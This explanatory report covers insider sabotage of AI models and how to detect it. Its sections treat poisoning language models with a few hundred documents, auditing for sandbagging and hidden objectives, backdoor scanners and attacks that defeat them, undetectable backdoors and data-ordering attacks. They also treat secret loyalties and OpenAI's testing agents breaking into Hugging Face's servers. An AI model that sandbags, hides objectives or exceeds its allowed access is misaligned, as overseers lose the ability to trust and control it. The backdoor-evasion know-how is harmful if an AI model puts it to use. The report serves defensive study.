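|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Not stopped | Possibly stopped | Stopped |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | Hand-made archive stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
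| TanStack, May 2026 | Not stopped | Possibly stopped | Stopped |

The waiting period works well because researchers found most of these releases within hours. It depends on someone examining new versions during the wait, and it would not have helped against the XZ backdoor, which Freund discovered after 34 days because he was running the new version himself.

Requiring a maintainer's approval may not stop a malicious release. TanStack's maintainers had just merged ordinary changes, so new versions waiting for approval would have looked like the releases they expected. To catch the malware, a maintainer would have had to open the packages or ask why the tests had failed. At XZ, Tan would have been the maintainer approving the release. If a second maintainer had to approve it, the decision would have fallen to Collin, who had trusted Tan enough to share the project.

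## Experiments on sabotage hidden in trained models

Once Freund suspected XZ Utils, he could open the build file and read what it did, because even a well-disguised program consists of instructions that an engineer can follow one at a time. A trained language model consists mostly of weights, often billions of them, and each answer depends on a great many at once. An engineer can look at every weight and still not know what the model will do when a particular word appears in a request. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". That is slightly too strong, because researchers can now extract some hidden behaviour from weights, but nobody can predict from them everything a model will do.

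A complete and accurate provenance record may not reveal a backdoor. A developer could keep every training document, every line of training code and a signed hash of the finished weights, and the model could still have a backdoor because a few of the documents taught it one. Researchers study this problem by planting hidden behaviour in their own models, so that they know what is there, and then measuring how little tampering is needed to plant it and how often others can find it. None of the models described below comes from a real case of sabotage.

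### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Most of the larger models were trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

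The team measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

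The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on selected examples. The team taught a model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests, but only after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the team increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

An outsider has to put such documents on web pages and hope the developer collects them, but an employee who prepares training data can add them directly. Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal them. If documents average 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), the largest training set has 260 million of them, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. A program could search the whole set for gibberish, but to find subtler sabotage, somebody would have to specify what to look for.

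Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards. The study makes it plausible that one employee could supply enough documents to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to sabotage a released chatbot.

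### What auditors find with different access

An exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025 is directly relevant to need-to-know access because it gave teams different levels of access to the same model. The company had trained the model with a hidden objective: to give whatever answers it expected the scoring system used in training to rate highly, even if they didn't serve the user. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not.

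This suggests that an auditor outside the compartment may miss what one inside would find. But only one team had restricted access, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show how much each helped.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a second team, had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how each model was trained.

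| Exercise | Auditors' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three teams | Weights and training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| Anthropic, fourth team | Questions and replies | Didn't find it |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | Test transcripts and prompting, for 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Final game, first phase | Also the models' internal activity, for 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
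| Final game, second phase | Also permission to train the models, for 80 person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

In the first phase of the final game, the auditors wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. They classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas calling all five harmless would have been right for three. In the second phase, they trained the models on correct answers, and a single example sharply raised the score of the sandbagging model they had missed. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it identified it. The exercise involved only one team of auditors and ten models, so it can't give a general error rate, but it shows that auditors can fail even when they have the weights.

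Auditors also need to be able to use the tools they are given. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only prompted the models. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much.

For a company with strict compartments, the training data may be more useful to share with an auditor, since it can contain the cause of a behaviour that the auditor would otherwise have to provoke. But an auditor who can read all the data becomes another insider with very broad access.

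### How often scanners find a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires a model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner relies on three tendencies of backdoored models. They often reproduce pieces of the data that poisoned them, they process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and they frequently respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner gets a model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers.

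*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. All 41 had backdoors that gave a fixed response, the kind the scanner handles best. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³).

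False alarms matter because sabotage is presumably rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Fewer than 2% of flagged models would then have a backdoor (0.00088 / 0.05083). The scanner also outputs a possible trigger, which an engineer can type in to see whether the model misbehaves. A false alarm should therefore take some testing time but needn't lead to accusations.

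Other researchers have found backdoors that the scanner would probably miss. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one that worked every time but whose trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 generated samples was related to the backdoor. The second test checked whether the model's free text would reveal the trigger and didn't run the full scanner.

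*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model with the original it was fine-tuned from, then ranks every token by how strongly the changes affect it, relative to the changes in a few harmless fine-tuned versions. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and a version used for detection flagged none of 6 clean models.

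The method did much worse against attackers who knew how it worked. Two kinds of attacker defeated it on every model tested, and one of them did so without weakening the backdoor. An insider may well know which scanner the company uses. The method also needs a trustworthy original model for comparison. If the insider had already poisoned the original, both models would contain the backdoor, and the comparison might show nothing unusual.

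Model size is another difficulty. Khilar cites a method that classifies models by their weights. It scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.50. In *Backdoor Mitigation*, a weight classifier detected one kind of attacker without false alarms but caught 0 of 22 cases of another, even though that attacker's backdoor always worked.

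In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has only the weights and an idea of what misbehaviour to fear, with no clean original model and no training data. They built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. Their best method tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often each caused the misbehaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and an investigator couldn't count on the list including it.

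Even when the planted trigger ranked first, the ranking could be meaningless. In one model, 97% of random tokens made the model label dangerous requests as safe, so there was little reason to single out the planted trigger. Another backdoor made the model turn negative whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk. Because it had no trigger word, searching through tokens can't easily reveal it.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

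*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, however much scanners improve, no practical one can find certain backdoors if some widely held assumptions in cryptography are true. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. Testing the program on ordinary applications doesn't reveal the backdoor.

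The result depends on what the bank can examine and on which mathematical problems are hard.

| What the auditor can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) | Nobody can efficiently forge a digital signature |
| Weights and training data | Classifiers built on random Fourier features, a method that passes data through randomly chosen waves | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution |
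| Weights and training data | Simple neural networks with one layer of random units | Nobody can efficiently find a fully connected group hidden in a large random network |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers have good reasons to believe them. In the last two rows, the dishonest company uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. Showing those numbers to the auditor doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones. The proofs for auditors who have the weights cover much simpler models than today's chatbots, so they don't show that an undetectable backdoor is possible in a large language model.

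Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more reassuring result about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels in poisoned data, which mark whether each example should set off the backdoor. Training on these examples produces a model that can recognise the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a recogniser too. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy will be wrong at most 5% of the time. If the trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training would have failed too.

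Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. But a defender needs examples of the trigger, which an investigator usually lacks. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly. An employee who runs the training may be able to do both, while someone who posts poisoned documents on the web normally can't do either.

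### Harm from the order of the data

The random numbers in a training run usually also determine the order of the training data. Training software goes through the data in small batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. Each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so the order affects the finished model.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested how much damage an attacker could do by changing only the order of a model's training data, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. An image classifier normally scored 90.5% on a standard test. When the attacker rearranged the images across batches, its best score fell to between 26% and 31%. A classifier for news articles fell from 91% to 57% in the worst case. Reordering whole batches did less harm. The image classifier still scored about 79%, and the news classifier did as well as before.

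The team also created backdoors using only genuine, correctly labelled images, by controlling which ones the model saw and when. These backdoors worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model during training and 68% if not, compared with 99% for a backdoor made with altered images. The models were small, and the attack on accuracy used the first pass through the data to prepare. Developers often train large language models on most of their text only once, which might make such an attack harder, although an insider could study the data beforehand.

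An investigator would find nothing wrong with the training set, and its hash would match the approved one. The useful record is a list of what went into each batch. If a known random seed determines the order of the examples, an auditor can recompute that order and compare it with the list. The clock-based seed alleged at ByteDance would have prevented this check unless the software had logged its value.

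### Signed weights

A signature is the simplest record that developers have proposed for models. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the organisation behind SLSA. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format. People from Google, the chip company NVIDIA and the AI security firm HiddenLayer wrote both.

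As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software computes a hash for every file in the model and lists the hashes. The developer then signs the list, so users can check the weights and the settings files together. In the version described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users also specify whose signature they expect.

Like other signatures, this one shows only that the files haven't changed since somebody signed them. If an insider swapped the weights between training and deployment, the signature would reveal the change. Insiders have an opportunity to do this because, as OpenSSF points out, different teams usually handle the two stages.

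Signing a model takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can process in less than two and a half minutes. NVIDIA reports that it signs each model version in this format. A company that keeps its weights secret could also sign them without outsiders knowing.

### Training logs

A good training log records which documents were used to train the model, which account added them and the order in which they were used, along with the code and the random numbers. It can't prove that the model is safe, and it is only as reliable as the software that produced it. It is most useful after somebody has found a trigger. If a scanner suggests that "ledger" is a trigger, an investigator can search the stored training data for that word and look up which account added the suspicious documents.

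Documents built around a trigger would also be better evidence of intent than a missing force limit, because they rarely arise by accident. But some developers keep poisoned documents to study backdoors, so investigators would need to rule out the possibility that an employee copied the wrong folder.

The log can be compact. Storing the order of the 260 million documents in the earlier example, with an eight-byte number for each, would take about 2 gigabytes. The tokens would take about a terabyte at four bytes each, which is still cheap to store. The bigger drawback is that an investigator needs broad access to search it all.

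The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published the code, intermediate copies of the models and the internal state of the training software. This let Souly and colleagues resume training one model from its halfway point and test a new backdoor. Large commercial developers presumably keep detailed logs too, but outsiders can't judge how complete they are. There is no established standard for such records. Sharif has proposed signed statements about training data, weights and deployment, but the proposal is one person's draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

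### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that particular data and code produced particular weights, without the checker having to repeat the whole run. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could do this and would very probably catch a trainer who cheated. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues devised would pass. The checker could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

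Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, which is already very expensive for a large model. The method suits a customer who has fixed the training procedure and is paying only for computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer's own engineers decide how to train the model, as at an AI company. No developer is publicly known to have produced such a proof for a large language model.

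Repeating only parts of the run takes less computation. Suppose a developer saves the model at 1,000 points during training, and an insider has tampered with 10 of the stretches between them. An auditor who reruns 50 stretches at random does about 5% of the original work and has a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one of the 10. Rounding errors make even reruns of untampered stretches differ slightly from the original, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an insider could try to keep the effects of tampering within that tolerance.

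The table compares what each record could reveal, assuming that it is accurate.

| Sabotage | Signed weights | Training log | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | No | Yes, if somebody recognises them | No |
| Data in a harmful order | No | Yes, if an auditor can recompute the order | Yes, if it covers the order |
| Tampered random numbers | No | Possibly not, because they can look honest | Yes, if the checker supplied the numbers |
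| Weights edited before signing | No | No | Yes |
| Weights replaced after signing | Yes | No | Yes |

Even a proof of training, the most demanding record to produce, would not expose the poisoned documents, because it would correctly show that the model had learned from them. The best time to catch them is when somebody adds them to the training data. A second person who must approve each new source can look through a file of 250 strange documents in an afternoon, but has little chance of finding them later among 260 million.

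## OpenAI 2026 and the move to need-to-know access

A second person can approve training data only if the company lets that person see it, and in 2026 OpenAI was narrowing what its staff could see. That autumn it found a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers. The company also dismissed three safety researchers over how they had handled sensitive information. Nobody has publicly accused any of the four of sabotage, but their cases led to an open argument about how many people inside an AI company should know its secrets.

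### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The charge covers intercepting conversations or trying to, and carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and one of his lawyers, William Pernik, denied that Alfozan had acted for a foreign party.

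No single record in the complaint shows who installed the recorder, and prosecutors relied on a combination of weaker records. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reports that the room had no camera in late September and that OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card.

Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it. For about a month up to 16 September, he also asked an internal AI tool about meeting-room calendars, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. He also asked where senior executives worked and when they met outside partners.

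The combined strength of such records as evidence depends on whether they are independent. Suppose one of a company's 3,000 employees planted a recorder, and each is equally likely at first to have done it. Three records are each 20 times as likely if a particular engineer did it as if someone else did. If the records are independent, these factors multiply to 8,000, and his probability rises from 1 in 3,000 to 73% (8,000 / (8,000 + 2,999)). But an engineer whose desk is near the room will naturally appear on camera, and he may also ask when the room is free. If one of the three records adds nothing for a reason like this, the combined factor falls to 400 and his probability to 12%.

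The most specific link came from a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife, which somebody used between 24 and 30 September to ask how to build, hide and remotely access an audio recorder. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports that prompts on 27 and 28 September mentioned the MAC address of the recorder that OpenAI later found. A MAC address normally identifies one network chip, so whoever typed those prompts had very probably handled the recorder or got the number from someone who had.

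The account's name doesn't establish who typed the prompts. Prosecutors wrote in the complaint that the account shared several identifiers and attributes with Alfozan's own. Married couples often share a home network, a payment card or a laptop, so such matches may identify only the household. In an October filing, described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors stated outright that he had used his wife's account. Good evidence for this would be a prompt sent from his work laptop, or over the office network while badge records placed him in the building. His wife presumably couldn't enter the conference room, which makes it more likely that he installed the recorder but doesn't show which of them asked the questions.

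The evidence from 5 October doesn't depend on the account. By then OpenAI had put a camera in the room, and it filmed Alfozan apparently looking behind the television. He might have looked out of curiosity if he had heard about the discovery. On about the same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room, together with his wallet and identification. Somebody could have planted it, but they would have needed a matching recorder. OpenAI credits its own AI models with identifying him, but a court will still need the log entries because a model's conclusion isn't a record of who did what.

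A search of his computer has since produced what looks like stronger evidence. On 23 November prosecutors wrote that it held hundreds of audio files, dozens of them recordings of conversations at OpenAI during September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Somebody had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and transcribed some with AI. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, attributes more than 160 hours of audio to the recorder behind the television. If somebody first installed the recorder on 28 September, it can't have captured that much, because it would have been there for three days at most. The earlier recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation.

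The charge has not changed. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the 27 October indictment is for intercepting conversations, not for economic espionage or trade secret theft. Prosecutors have described the defendant's frequent contact with Saudi officials and a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for 12 October. But in November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

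On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material. Under federal law, theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so possession alone doesn't prove it. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

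### Who could read OpenAI's code

Some former employees were not surprised by the recorder. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of internal warnings about security. The company kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Researchers also kept much of their documentation on GitHub and Slack.

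OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository leaves out some of its code, critical details of its models and the model weights. Both accounts can be true, since someone can learn a good deal about a project from a repository that lacks its most valuable parts. According to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. If so, an outsider needed only a few employees' accounts to reach code from across the company.

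In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Nobody had found the recorder yet, so a more likely reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But Zafar relays a report in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company had earlier let go members of its insider risk team.

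The former employees described who could read the code. Read access is enough to copy a design, but a saboteur has to change the code, so none of this shows that employees could sabotage each other's projects. However, three people told Reuters that staff often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models, and that these changes did not always go through security tests. An insider could have weakened a sandbox and made the change look like routine work. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

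### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the day after staff found the recorder, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The investigation into them had started after a September article about the design of GPT-6 Astra, a new model whose reasoning is reportedly harder for people to follow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

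Security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Missing messages can't show whether anyone leaked a design, and people who worry about security also turn on this setting for ordinary reasons.

OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. It hasn't published the details. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, and wrote that it had never fired anyone for raising them.

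In an open letter, the researchers denied being the source of the article and said they had worked within the company's norms. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that "talking to METR" was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. The letter also described internal policies that people were still writing during the investigation, which would make it hard to establish later who had broken which rule.

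According to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Wang wrote that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said that her phone mixed that inbox with her own, that she opened a sensitive email by mistake, and that she told the executive immediately. The mail server's log would look the same whether she opened the email by mistake or out of curiosity. Her request to the IT department would support her account if it was dated before she opened the email, because somebody who wanted to read an executive's mail would be unlikely to ask to lose access to it.

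### For and against compartments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for tighter security in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This is decent evidence for compartments, because it suggests an intruder could read whatever every employee could. Weak compartments at the CIA allowed similar damage on a larger scale. Compartments also leave investigators with fewer suspects.

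People who favour security can disagree about what is secret. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

One objection is that compartments slow research down. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", although he was describing their priorities and not necessarily defending them. AI research also has a tradition of open discussion, which companies use to attract staff. A slowdown is plausible, since an engineer who can't read a colleague's code has to ask for help or write it again, but none of these people has offered a measurement of it.

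The other objection is that secrecy keeps safety staff and outsiders from seeing problems. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in a 2024 open letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. In 2026 Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in late October to protect whistleblowers.

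The evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone comes mainly from the three researchers, who have a grievance. Such an effect is also hard to measure, because concerns that employees keep to themselves leave no record. There is better evidence that secrecy limits auditors. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but excludes some categories of information, including model architectures (the internal designs of models). METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. The fired researchers had been especially worried about new architectures, so an exclusion like Anthropic's could cover what a safety auditor needs to examine.

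The risk of sabotage depends on how many people can read a file as well as how many can change it. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of noticing something odd in a file during a year. With 300 people, the chance that at least one notices is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and with 5 it is about 5%. These figures are invented, and in practice most people with access never open the file. Still, a company that worried only about sabotage would let many people read its code but few change it. If it also worries about theft, it has to restrict reading. It could then give a few safety staff access to every compartment and log what they open.

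### What developers promise about insiders

Most published commitments deal with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale, with five security levels defined by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few controlled systems and letting fewer people access them. These measures would also make it harder to swap or edit the weights, but they don't stop an engineer from adding poisoned documents to the training data.

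In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections, including two-party authorisation, under which an employee needs a second person's approval to access model weights. It also announced stricter control of changes to its systems, which is relevant to sabotage. But its security standard did not cover insiders working under a state's control or "sophisticated insiders", a category that included people with lasting access to systems that process the weights. This is a large exclusion, because those employees are the best placed to alter a model.

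Anthropic went further in the plans that accompanied its rewritten safety policy of February 2026. It aims to keep comprehensive central records of its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such records could help trace poisoned data as well as theft. Anthropic describes these plans as public goals, not firm commitments.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND-style security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The recommended level rises with how much a model could automate AI research. These levels are mainly meant to keep the weights from leaving the company.

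The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives a more specific list of insider measures. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to run background checks on anyone who could read or change unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. They may use other measures that achieve the same security goals. The code explicitly mentions sabotage by AI models, but a check for tampered data should work whoever did the tampering.

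| Commitment | Theft by insiders | Sabotage by insiders |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3 and above | Covered | Indirectly, through limits on access |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Covered, except by the excluded insiders | Partly, through control of changes |
| Anthropic, 2026 plan for central records | A goal | A goal |
| Google DeepMind | Covered at the higher levels | Indirectly |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered | Partly, through checks on training data |

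### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a kind of sabotage that these commitments barely address. They worry that somebody could train a model to secretly serve one person, such as the head of the company or of a government, while it behaves normally for everyone else. They call this a secret loyalty. If engineers then used the model to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

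Their proposals include auditing models for secret loyalties, using strong security to prevent tampering, and telling people outside the small group that controls a model what it can do. Audits are worth doing, though they can miss hidden behaviour.

Need-to-know access could make this kind of sabotage easier, because a chief executive who wanted a loyal model would need the cooperation of fewer people. Two-party authorisation wouldn't prevent it if the second party reports to the chief executive. A stricter version would require approval from an outsider the chief executive can't dismiss, and would keep a copy of the training log outside the company. The outsider would need to see the training data, which is among the secrets AI companies are most reluctant to share.

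## AI agents that act under staff or service accounts

In the sabotage cases so far, a person made the harmful change, even when nobody could establish who. It is no longer safe to assume this, because a coding agent could also make such a change. A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself, sometimes for hours, after somebody gives it a task. It needs an account to do this, often an employee's own or a service account (a login meant for programs).

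If engineer A runs an agent on her laptop, the agent normally uses her Git settings and credential. The commit lists A as its author, the push log lists her account, and the badge system shows her in the building. These records are all accurate, but A may never have read the line that removed the robot arm's force limit. A service account has the same problem as robot-dev, except that hundreds of agents may share the credential. Copies of one model also write in much the same style, so the code offers few clues about which copy wrote it.

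Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic made this count itself, and it measures lines of code, not decisions. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the figure conservative, partly because its system for attributing lines has gaps. Anthropic therefore can't always tell which lines Claude wrote. By comparison, a study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub.

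The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. If reviewers spent the same total time as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Claude also reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Claude's review helps catch mistakes, but it doesn't meet the requirement for two-person review, because a model reviewing code written by its own copies is not an independent second person.

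### What a co-author line records

Many coding tools end the commit message with a line such as "Co-authored-by: Coding Agent", followed by an email address. GitHub then displays the agent's name beside the author's. Programmers were already using such lines to credit colleagues, and the line only has to contain a name and an address.

| Question | Answer in the co-author line | Better record |
|---|---|---|
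| Which model wrote the code? | Sometimes a model name, rarely the exact version and settings | The log of the agent's session |
| What did somebody tell it to do? | None | The saved instructions, including the system prompt |
| Which lines did it write? | None | The session's history of edits |
| What else had it read? | None | The session log, with the files and web pages it opened |
| Who approved the result? | None | The review record |

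The line is ordinary text, and signing the commit doesn't make it true. Whoever writes the commit message can add the line by hand or delete it, and some tools have a setting that turns it off. A colleague who combines several commits into one when merging them can also lose or rewrite it.

The presence or absence of a line crediting an agent is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The TanStack attacker put the name "claude" on a malicious commit. An insider who wrote a harmful change by hand would have a good reason to credit an agent, because "the AI did it" is now a believable excuse.

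### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents in these tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Neither company knew at first that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) blamed an autonomous agent system but named no operator. The company had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events but didn't know which model had produced them. The agents had used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, so account names in the company's logs could point to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

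Hugging Face later said it had recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and had matched them with other records (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). This gave the company an unusually good account of what the attacker did, but not of who had started the agents or what task they had.

OpenAI had that information but hadn't connected it to the attack. On 27 June its staff had traced suspicious activity on its research network to the same kind of test, and decided not to stop the run. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI says its security staff investigated a separate alert on 19 July and the next day found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on another service. They reported the credentials to Hugging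 Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

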